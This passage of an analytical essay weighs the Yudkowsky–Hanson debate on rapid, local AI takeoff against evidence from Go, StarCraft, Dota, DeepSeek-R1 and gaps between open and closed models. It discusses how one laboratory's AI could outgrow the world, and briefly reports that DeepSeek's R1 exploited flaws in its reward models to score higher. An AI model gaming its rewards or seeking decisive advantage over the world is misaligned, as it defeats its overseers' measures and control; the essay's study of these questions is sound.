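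Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. Learning from others requires a brain capable of it, and he could call that ability architecture, as he does in the last part of the "world-wrecking assumption". Henrich's evidence matters more for Hanson's repeated question in 2011 about how many more changes of this kind remain to be found (pp. 450, 455). If the great human advance was gaining access to other people's knowledge, an AI that can read has made the same advance, but so have its rivals, and the AI would need some further advantage to outgrow them all.

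### Counting games

A third commenter estimated how efficiently AlphaGo Zero had learned. The commenter guessed that a serious player plays two games a day for 60 years, or about 44,000 games, and that 120 million people have played Go in history. That comes to about 5.25 × 10¹² games. AlphaGo Zero had played about five million, so it seemed to have learned roughly a million times more efficiently than humanity.

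ChristianKl, who knew Go, doubted that the number of games meant much. A large part of playing is "reading", or mentally working out how different moves would continue, and a player probably learns no more from ten quick games in four hours than from one long one. High-level players also train by solving set problems and discussing finished games together. Zvi, who had played little Go, thought the same was true of every other board and card game he knew. Once players have some basic experience, they improve through analysis and deliberate practice. The total number of games played by millions of people is therefore almost useless for estimating how much humanity had to do to reach its level of skill.

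The same figures can make the program look very inefficient. The three-day run used 4.9 million games, which is about 110 lifetimes of play at two games a day. With 1,600 simulations per move and about 250 moves per game, AlphaGo Zero ran around two trillion simulations. The commenter who made the estimate also wrote that people should be really worried if a later version needed only 44,000 games, about one lifetime's worth.

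Only a narrower point survives from the estimate, and the same commenter made it in reply. People learn Go both by playing and by receiving knowledge from others through books, problems and discussion, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them through play alone. How far this result applies to other skills depends on how much of each skill a learner can pick up through direct practice, which the commenter suggested measuring for fields such as physics and programming.

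Chess provided a partial test within weeks. A commenter called gjm had doubted that the method would work well there, because a simple count of the pieces already indicates much about who is winning and fast search can work out the rest. DeepMind's AlphaZero then beat Stockfish. But gjm estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much processing power in the match. If each doubling of speed is worth 20 Elo points, the same increase would have given Stockfish about 240 points, at least as many as it lost by. The estimate is rough, because the 20 points were a guess and Stockfish could not have used Google's chips in the same way, but it does show that AlphaZero's win did not prove hand-refined chess knowledge worthless. AlphaZero had still found its own replacement for that knowledge in a few hours, which was Yudkowsky's main point.

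### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

In November 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, published the essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His argument resembled Hanson's, but he went further, arguing that most of human intelligence lies outside the brain. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage the next month, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

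Chollet described a brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up outside human society do not develop human intelligence, and that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and a language of fewer than 5,000 words. He also argued that today's most intelligent people do not have power in proportion to their IQs. He concluded that the environment, rather than the brain, limits human ability, so a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more than a clever person does now. In his view, only civilisation as a whole, with its books, computers and mathematics, could build an AI more intelligent than a person, and that AI, like a person, could not build a more intelligent AI alone.

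Yudkowsky used AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample to Chollet's reasoning. People preserve the art of Go in records of old games and in living teachers, and not even the most talented person could reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. Chollet's reasoning implies that this should limit what any single mind can do, but AlphaGo Zero reinvented the art in three days. Yudkowsky asked what would stop an "AGI Zero" from doing the same with reasoning or scientific investigation. He added that humanity "taught itself by a certain sort of self-play; we didn't learn from aliens".

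That remark is the best answer to the objection about testimony, since somebody must have discovered each fact before anyone could pass it on. But people made those discoveries by sailing, digging and experimenting, only as fast as physical processes allowed. AlphaGo Zero had an exact simulator of Go and could play thousands of games at once. An AI trying to rediscover chemistry would have no such simulator, and thinking faster would not by itself make experiments finish sooner. Yudkowsky argued that an AI's need for some experience does not show that it needs a lot, or that gathering it takes three decades rather than three days.

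He supported this with a simple mathematical example. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world contains patterns, and that a general method can exploit them at little cost. Suppose someone is predicting a coin that may be biased. Laplace's rule of succession says that after *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next toss is

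(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule assumes that every degree of bias was equally likely at the start. Take a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. A specialist who already knows this predicts 73% from the first toss, while Laplace's rule begins at 50%. After 9 heads in 12 tosses, the rule gives 10/14, or 71%. After 146 heads in 200, it gives 147/202, or 72.8%, which is almost as good as the specialist's prediction. The rule would have done just as well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, while the specialist would have kept wrongly predicting 73%.

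Built-in knowledge helps little with a single coin because there is only one number to learn and the coin can be tossed as often as needed. The facts in the testimony objection are more like millions of different coins, each needing its own tosses. A good learner can save effort where facts follow a shared pattern, such as a physical law, but not where each fact is unrelated to the others.

Yudkowsky also argued that children who grow up without human contact don't show how much of human intelligence comes from culture. Evolution tends to rely on anything that is always present. The visual cortex needs light in childhood to develop properly, but much of its design may still be in the genes. Similarly, children have always grown up among people, so their minds may need company to develop even if company supplies little of the information.

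Yudkowsky's example of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, is less convincing. Kasparov once beat thousands of players who chose their moves together in an online forum, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine inefficiently, so one somewhat better mind can defeat a great many. The game supports that claim, but it isn't evidence that a mind can do without the knowledge of others, because Kasparov had learned from chess books and teachers.

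Chollet argued that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time but has progressed only linearly, because bottlenecks appear whenever one part speeds up. Yudkowsky answered that world economic output has grown exponentially, so people must keep finding ways around the bottlenecks. He broadly agreed that recent scientific progress looks linear, but he blamed human bureaucracies, which he said a single AI would not have.

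### StarCraft and Dota

Zvi asked in 2017 whether learning by self-play would still work in games with hidden information, such as poker. A program that plays only itself may never learn to counter strategies it has trained itself not to use. Within two years, DeepMind and OpenAI had tried two video games that hide much of the action from each side and require thousands of decisions per match.

DeepMind chose StarCraft II, in which players run an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that there are about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Their program, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate recorded human games, and imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. It then improved by playing against other versions of itself until it ranked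 above 99.8% of them.

AlphaStar needed human games because good strategies are hard to find by chance. Suppose a program has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft and uses them badly, it will lose more often, so it learns to avoid aircraft. It is then very unlikely to find the thousands of correct steps needed to win with them. DeepMind therefore rewarded the program during some of its training for following strategies taken from human games, and penalised it for straying too far from human play.

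Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each use of human games contributed, in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of the game's three races. They set the bottom of the rating scale at 0, the rating they assigned to a program that never acts.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with a penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
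| As above, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

The game's "very easy" computer opponent scored 418 on this scale, so AlphaStar trained without human games was worse than an opponent designed for beginners. This is almost the reverse of the result in Go. The test used a limited amount of training, so self-play might have reached the same level with more, but the result shows how much training the human games saved.

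DeepMind also found a weakness in self-play. In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, so a program that plays only its latest version can keep cycling through the same strategies. Plain self-play gave AlphaStar a high rating, but the program became worse at beating some of its own past versions. To fix this, DeepMind used a league of opponents, some of which trained specifically to find the main program's weaknesses.

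*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the predictions in the debate, cites StarCraft as slight evidence for Hanson and wrongly adds that OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 also needed human data to get started. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that the program, OpenAI Five, trained through self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older versions. They contrast it with AlphaStar, which used statistics from human games.

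In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes compete in matches that last about 45 minutes. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then played 7,257 games against the public over four days and won 99.4% of them. Many opponents gave up, which counted as a win for the program, but it still won about 99% of the games that people finished. Only 29 teams beat it, so self-play had left few weaknesses that players could find in that time.

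OpenAI Five also relied on human knowledge in other ways. Programmers wrote fixed rules for the order in which heroes bought items and acquired abilities. The team used its knowledge of the game to design a reward for intermediate successes, such as collecting resources, and found this important for training. The program handled only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The team thought the program would eventually have played better without the fixed rules, but it reached superhuman play before they removed them.

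The second training run of OpenAI Five showed how much the developers had learned from the first. The first run lasted ten months, during which the team kept changing its code and the publisher kept changing the game. For the second, OpenAI trained a new program from scratch with the final code, settings and version of the game. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing power, and the new program won over 98% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues note that they could not have done this without the lessons of the first run. Those lessons were now in the code and settings. Yudkowsky might count them as architecture, while Hanson might see an accumulation of many small improvements.

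### Language models and the "world-wrecking assumption"

Language models, which learn by predicting text, depend on human knowledge far more than either game program did. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives this more weight than the games, because GPT-4, the leading model at the time, had learned from a large share of everything people have written and was much more general than any game player. Developers also put great effort into choosing that text, including deciding how much of it should be computer code. The data section of Google's PaLM 2 paper had 18 authors, more than the architecture section. The review still does not declare a winner, because it is unclear whether language models or programs like AlphaGo Zero are the better guide to future general intelligence.

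As of December 2026, that doubt is hard to maintain, since the most capable general systems were all developed from language models. Their success supports the first two parts of the assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, that the world contains a great deal a program cannot work out by itself and that people had already gathered much of it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without studying their games, but no general system has achieved the equivalent for knowledge of the world.

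The last part of the assumption now looks wrong, because AIs can absorb human knowledge quickly. A training run takes months and covers more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. In 2011 Hanson expected computers to acquire the contents of human heads slowly, one kind of algorithm after another (p. 453). Yudkowsky came closer by imagining an AI that would draw its knowledge from the internet, but he had the order wrong. He thought a team would first use a few key insights to build an AI that could understand what it read, and that the AI would then do the reading. Language models acquire most of their understanding by reading.

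Accumulated knowledge therefore turned out to be necessary but not much of a barrier, which fits neither man's argument well. Hanson was right that a powerful mind needs a great deal of knowledge, but he had treated this as a reason to expect gradual progress. Yudkowsky was right that a machine could take in that knowledge quickly, but AlphaGo Zero was poor evidence for this because it took in none.

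### Reasoning without human examples

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came closer to repeating the AlphaGo Zero experiment outside games. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve mathematics and programming problems without human examples of how to reason through them. The company suspected that such examples hold a model back by tying it to human ways of thinking, much as Yudkowsky had said of human Go knowledge.

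DeepSeek gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. Training then compared the 16 solutions with one another, using the formula

*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation)

Here *r* is the reward for one solution, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. *A* determines how strongly training makes similar solutions more or less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, then, ignoring the format reward, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution therefore gets an *A* of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

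Over 10,400 training steps with 32 problems each, the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human competitors' average. It also began to check its own work and try other approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often as it did so.

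The comparison with AlphaGo Zero fails because DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had already learned from a huge amount of text, rather than from random settings. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the models' reasoning, attributes R1-Zero's abilities to this earlier training followed by reinforcement learning.

The formula shows why the earlier training mattered. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. A network with random settings would produce gibberish and almost never a correct answer. The base model, at 15.6%, averages two or three correct answers in every 16, which is enough to learn from. In Go, by contrast, even a game between two random players has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero received useful information from its first game.

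DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still good evidence for a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, that a model that has absorbed enough human knowledge can make large gains without copying human solutions. Copying may even do some harm. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when DeepSeek trained its later model, R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the reasoning easier for people to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

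Chollet, who in 2017 had described all existing AI as highly specialised, was impressed by o3, a similar system from OpenAI. It scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles meant to test whether a system can adapt to new tasks, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024), but did not say whether he had changed his mind about an intelligence explosion. OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, so this kind of task was not entirely new to it.

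DeepSeek's method also depended on having answers that a computer can check. R1-Zero did poorly at writing and at answering open-ended questions, where no simple rule separates right from wrong. To improve R1 in these areas, DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, a step it had skipped with R1-Zero. It also trained separate models to judge how helpful and safe an answer was. When DeepSeek trained R1 on these judgements for too long, R1 began to exploit their flaws to earn higher scores.

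## Whether one laboratory can pull far ahead of the rest

Yudkowsky's second inference was that a single laboratory can pull far ahead. He was arguing against Hanson's expectation that AI would need parts from a great many firms. A laboratory that depends on such parts cannot get far ahead, because its rivals can buy them too. DeepMind had got far ahead in Go with a program that needed very few of them.

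Yudkowsky named two advantages, Google's chips and DeepMind's expertise. Either would explain a lead, but neither reinforces itself as the gains in a foom do. AlphaGo Zero's improvement at Go did not give DeepMind better chips or more skilled researchers. A rival could make up for the chips by spending money, and for the expertise by reading DeepMind's papers or hiring its staff.

Hanson could point out that one important component of AlphaGo Zero, the residual network, came from outside DeepMind. But it was a published idea that anyone could use for free, and DeepMind did not need a long chain of suppliers to turn it into a Go program.

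Yudkowsky was attacking Hanson's reason for thinking that one laboratory could not get far ahead, so a lead from any cause supports his argument, whether or not AlphaGo Zero was a small foom. However, Hanson had already accepted in 2008 that small teams sometimes gain disproportionate power suddenly (Hanson and Yudkowsky, p. 10). A short lead is compatible with both views, so the strength of the evidence depends on how long DeepMind's lead lasted.

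### The 2008 argument about sharing

In November 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead (pp. 12–14). The winner's margin tends to be large when competitors have very unequal resources, when past wins make it easier to win again, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be small when firms need inputs from one another, when information leaks, and when common standards help rivals use what leaks. Hanson thought that farming and industry had produced less one-sided outcomes than the origin of life mainly because information leaked much more easily by then.

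Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added other factors, including how much the competitors' designs differ and "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement (pp. 15–16). He thought such factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and he did not see why AIs should build on past wins any better than human teams with tools (p. 17).

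Yudkowsky later explained why differences in design would keep one AI's improvements from spreading to others (pp. 278–281). Suppose two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it. Even if they run the same code, they now in effect think in different languages. AIs with different designs would have even more trouble exchanging what they had learned. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 could get databases of examples, such as chess games, but could not buy ready-made understanding to plug into a new program. Cheaper computing would make it even easier to share the raw data and let each AI do its own learning.

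He applied the same reasoning to improvements in code, since an AI can modify its own program more easily than it can sell the change to an AI that runs a different program. He allowed that a new general algorithm might be worth selling. But AIs able to understand and install such algorithms could already do AI research, so he expected a takeoff to have begun by then. Even if AIs could trade improvements, people could not install them, so humanity would be like a country that no one can invest in (p. 282).

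Yudkowsky based this argument on the variety of AI designs in 2008 and said it would hold unless that situation changed drastically (p. 279).

### How quickly others rebuilt AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind published its method but not its code or the trained network. Before the end of 2017, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto had started an open-source copy, Leela Zero. According to the project page, it is a fairly faithful reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, whose network would take an estimated 1,700 years to recompute on ordinary hardware. Pascutto therefore asked the public to help. Volunteers ran a program that played training games in the background and uploaded each result to a central server.

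Facebook had enough hardware to move faster. In *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced on 2 May that their team had started rebuilding AlphaGo Zero earlier that year and was releasing the code and a trained model. ELF OpenGo had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, using a single GPU and 50 seconds per move while the players had unlimited time. It had also beaten Leela Zero, then the strongest publicly available program, by 198 games to 2.

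In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) give longer final records for this early version of 20–0 against the same professionals and 980–18 against Leela Zero. They then trained a new version from scratch, using 2,000 GPUs to play the games. It reached superhuman strength after nine days and played about 20 million games over the full 16 days of training.

These results weaken both of Yudkowsky's explanations. Facebook used no TPUs, so a rival did not need Google's chips, although Tian and colleagues noted that most researchers could not afford computing on this scale. DeepMind's expertise was also fairly easy to reproduce. Its articles omitted several settings, so the Facebook team chose its own values.

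The need for enormous hardware did not last either. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, a program by David Wu, who worked at Jane Street, the trading firm where Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated in 2011. According to a 2020 revision of the paper, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on an average of about 27 GPUs. That is about 1.4 years of work for one GPU (27 × 19 / 365), roughly one-fiftieth of the 74 or so years that ELF OpenGo needed.

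| Program | Public since | Months after October 2017 | Hardware for training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | Late 2017 | Under 3 | Volunteers' computers | Superhuman by early 2019 |
| ELF OpenGo, early version | May 2018 | 6.5 | Unpublished | 20–0 against top professionals |
| ELF OpenGo, final version | February 2019 | 16 | 2,000 GPUs for 16 days | About 150 Elo above the early version |
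| KataGo | February 2019 | 16 | About 27 GPUs for 19 days | Won 60–64% of games against ELF OpenGo |

Facebook's release shows that outsiders needed six and a half months to reach superhuman play once they knew the method. DeepMind's lead was longer than that, because it had finished AlphaGo Zero before publishing. The release doesn't show that Facebook had fully caught up, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero for others to play against. Tian and colleagues thought their 20-block network was arguably comparable to DeepMind's networks of that size, but the strongest AlphaGo Zero had 40 blocks.

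DeepMind also chose to publish its method, and Facebook started from it. A laboratory that wanted to preserve its advantage, such as one hoping to dominate the world, would have kept the method secret. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, writing that competitors racing for a decisive prize would share less (p. 16). The Go programs therefore show only how fast a lead disappears when the leader explains its method.

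A commenter on Overcoming Bias had predicted in 2016 that this kind of program would be hard to monopolise. If a version of AlphaGo could design houses, the commenter argued, many people would want it, but none would pay more than it cost to build their own, which would be low because Google had put so few resources into AlphaGo. Google had put in more than the commenter supposed, but the prediction was right about Go. Within seven months of the *Nature* article, anyone could download a superhuman Go program for free.

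### Where KataGo's savings came from

KataGo is also evidence on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Wu trained versions of the program, each missing one feature, for about two days and estimated how much longer each needed to reach the same strength.

| Feature | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Searching deeply on only some moves, so as to finish more games | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then leaving the bad ones out of training | 1.25 |
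| Letting the network take the whole board into account at once | 1.60 |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Also predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 |
| Built-in facts about Go, such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55 |

The fifth feature shows how such improvements work. When AlphaGo Zero loses a game, the only feedback its network gets about the loss is the result, which doesn't identify the part of the board responsible. KataGo's training also compares the network's forecast for each point with the final board, which shows where the forecast was wrong.

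None of the six features alone doubled the speed of learning, but multiplying their individual speedups gives a factor of about nine. Wu thought this was an underestimate because several of the features were becoming more useful as training went on. He attributed some of the remaining difference to better engineering. Many of the ideas came from other people's work, including image recognition research, an earlier Go program from Facebook, and Leela Zero. This is close to Hanson's account of small insights accumulating in a community, but the community was refining a complete design that DeepMind had supplied.

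### Knowledge passing between AIs

People also transferred what one Go program had learned to another, which Yudkowsky had expected to be difficult. In the May 2018 forum thread *Facebook release Zero bot, open source code/weights*, a player called Uberdude reported that someone had converted ELF OpenGo's weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned, into a format that Leela Zero could use. The organisers cancelled the first match because the conversion had gone wrong, but Wu later ran ELF OpenGo's final network inside Leela Zero's program. He also noted that Leela Zero had trained on games from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably made it learn faster.

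Yudkowsky had allowed for exchanges between AIs with the same architecture, and both of these programs had copied AlphaGo Zero's. The training games also fit his prediction that AIs would share data and do the learning themselves. He seems to have been right about how sharing would work but wrong that gains would therefore stay local. Developers copy a good published design, which makes their programs compatible, and data from a stronger program can pass on much of its skill.

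Language models can share knowledge even when their designs differ, because they can all read and write text. DeepSeek, for example, trained smaller models from other companies on solutions that its R1 model had written, which made those models much better at reasoning. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it would take immense work just to set up a language for different AIs to exchange facts (p. 279), but human language turned out to serve that purpose.

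### Leads among language models

In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reread the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay and commented that much of it also applied to GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. GPT-3 had a simple, off-the-shelf design and a lot of computing power, and it beat many specialised systems without extra training. He was less sure that it showed one project pulling far ahead, since specialised systems were still better at many tasks. But he would have bet that no other system came close to it across a wide range of tasks without extra training. About a year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everything else and had only just been clearly surpassed.

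Later estimates mostly compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between an open model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

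The measured gap depends heavily on the test. OpenAI released GPT-4o 71 days before Llama 3.1, so Raschka's scale presumably rates the two as equal. But SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, averaged four other tests and found that open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune their models to public tests.

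The gap also varies by skill. On a general index from the research group Epoch AI, open models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the best open model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it four months behind the best closed models on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks that require long planning. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI based the estimate for simulated attacks on fewer tests and gave it less weight. The first gap is shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI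 had measured for models from 2025, and the second is near the low end of that range.

The gap between the leading laboratory and its closest rival matters more to the foom debate than the gap between the leader and the best free model, and it is smaller. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, with Google closer to them than at any time since February. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another index at its launch that month, behind only an Anthropic model at 58 and ahead of leading OpenAI and Google models at 53.

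Chips still matter, as Yudkowsky suggested, but they have not produced a long lead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Yet on Raschka's scale, the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best American closed one.

The market that produced these models does not closely match either man's picture. The newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, far fewer than the large community of developers Hanson described. That is still more than the single leader Yudkowsky described, and many other companies follow a few months behind.

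### Three kinds of lead

A laboratory can be far ahead in time, measured by how long rivals would take to reach its present level, or in one skill, measured by how much better it is at a particular task. A foom requires a lead over the rest of the world combined. In October 2017 DeepMind had a very large lead in one skill and a lead in time of perhaps a year, but no lead over the rest of the world combined.

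A lead in time tells us little about relative ability unless we also know how fast ability is growing. If it doubles every *D* days, a leader who is *L* days ahead is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the nearest rival. With Raschka's 93 days, this gives:

| Time for ability to double | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.2 times |
| One month | 8.6 times |
| One week | 10,000 times |

Hanson himself guessed that the economy would double every week to every month after its next great jump. If the rest of the world combined were 1,000 times as capable as the leader's nearest rival, the leader would need to be about ten doublings ahead of that rival to match the rest of the world. A 93-day lead would be enough if ability doubled every nine days. The short leads of recent years therefore do not rule out a foom, because a lead of the same length could mean a far larger gap in ability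 during a fast takeoff.

This calculation assumes that rivals would still need 93 days to catch up. If copying sped up as much as everything else, moving from yearly to weekly doubling would cut the lag to less than two days, and the leader would still be only 1.2 times as capable as its rivals. Hanson's case depends on leaks, trade and imitation speeding up as much as AI progress does. Yudkowsky expected an AI to speed up its own improvement while its rivals went on copying at human speed.

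The calculation also treats ability as a single quantity. Another commenter on Overcoming Bias objected in 2016 to measuring power by economic output, since an AI might be able to take over the world even if it couldn't manufacture anything.

Unreleased models make it hard to know how large the current leads are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Kokotajlo had the same doubt about GPT-3. The dates for open models are also imprecise. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service 12 days before releasing the weights, so counting from that date would put it 52 days behind instead of 64. Private models are the more serious problem for this debate, because a company following the plan of Hanson's imaginary UberTool would keep its best system for its own research, and comparisons of released models would not reveal its lead.

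## Whether ability can jump without self-improvement

Yudkowsky's third inference was that progress can look like a foom without any self-improvement. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, and people had made all the improvements.

Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero relied less on self-improvement than his 2008 case, in which it was the main reason to expect abrupt progress. Direct evidence about self-improvement could arrive only once an AI could redesign itself, which might be too late to prepare. If ordinary research can also produce abrupt gains, people can study the speed of AI progress in existing programs. Yudkowsky thought the debate could begin to settle in favour of fast gains before it reached what he had considered "the good parts".

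Fast progress by human researchers, however, supports only the "rapid" part of a foom, not the "local" part. In the 2008 argument, self-improvement explained both why progress would be fast and why it would stay in one place. When people make the improvements, rivals can copy them, as happened in Go.

### The trend in Go before AlphaGo

Whether Go programs jumped depends on how fast they had been improving before. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), which MIRI published almost two years before the Fan Hui match, collected the records. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. One amateur grade, or dan, is worth about one stone. Programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, and roughly half of that gain came from faster hardware. Doubling a program's computing power added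 about 100 Elo points, though each further doubling added less.

Progress was less regular from one year to the next. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a yearly computer Go tournament, played strong teenage players for a prize. The handicap at which programs could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years.

Yudkowsky's two years cover only the last part of Go programs' progress, from below professional level to above it. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman level in 2017.

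Even steady progress would have crossed that last part fairly quickly. If "never close to winning" means a 1% chance against a top professional and "strongly superhuman" means a 99% chance, the two are about 1,600 Elo points apart. Christiano later put the old trend at about 200 points a year, which would cover that gap in eight years, whereas DeepMind gained more than 1,600 points in two.

The ratings from the *Nature* article show when the extra progress came. The last column converts each gain into years at the old rate.

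| Step | Elo gained | Time taken | Years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee | 595 | 5 months | 3.0 |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master | 1,119 | 10 months | 5.6 |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero | 327 | 9 months | 1.6 |
| Whole period | 2,041 | 2 years | 10.2 |

DeepMind therefore made about ten years of progress in two. AlphaGo Zero, the program that reopened the debate, made the smallest of the three steps. But Master already used AlphaGo Zero's learning method and network design, so it is fairer to credit the new method with the last two steps together, about seven years of progress in 19 months. The true figure may be lower, because games between related programs can exaggerate differences in strength.

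### Hardware, data and effort

Yudkowsky had claimed a jump in a Facebook post on 27 January 2016, as soon as DeepMind announced the victory over Fan Hui. He wrote that computer Go had moved at least a decade ahead of its trend, and he took this as a sign that advanced AI might be close. He had not seen Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 or robotic cars as such a sign. Because a neural network had done well at a game that people learn by intuition, he suspected that current algorithms captured something basic to human intelligence. He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in computer programming.

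On Christiano's figures, the program that beat Fan Hui was about 1,160 points stronger than the best programs of 2012. That was almost six years' progress in three to four years, which put it two or three years ahead of the trend, not a decade. AlphaGo Master, which came later, departed further from the trend.

Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, argued on the eve of the Lee Sedol match that even a modest lead over the trend needed correcting. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, pointed out that AlphaGo differed from earlier programs in more than its algorithms:

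- **Hardware.** The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs. Brundage could find no earlier Go program, apart from Facebook's, that used GPUs at all. With 48 processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading programs before it.
- **Effort.** DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while individuals, pairs or small university groups wrote most other Go programs.
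- **Data.** AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and Brundage did not know whether its competitors had anything comparable.

Other programs had also begun to improve faster. Facebook's Go program gained two or three dan within a few months by using neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of reported performance, but might not be ahead of a trend adjusted for the extra people and machines.

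These corrections help explain the gain but don't reduce it. Extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to over 3,000, from amateur to professional strength. Brundage inferred that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of the possible range of skill. He thought that if DeepMind had run the same project 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken AlphaGo from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Yudkowsky had described much the same danger in 2008, when he imagined an AI that suddenly acquired far more computing power.

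Brundage also wrote that people should think more highly of these methods if self-play alone ever produced comparable strength. AlphaGo Zero met that condition 19 months later and played on four TPUs instead of a large cluster. His hardware correction therefore applies less to its matches but still applies to its training, which used an unprecedented amount of computation.

### What forecasters expected

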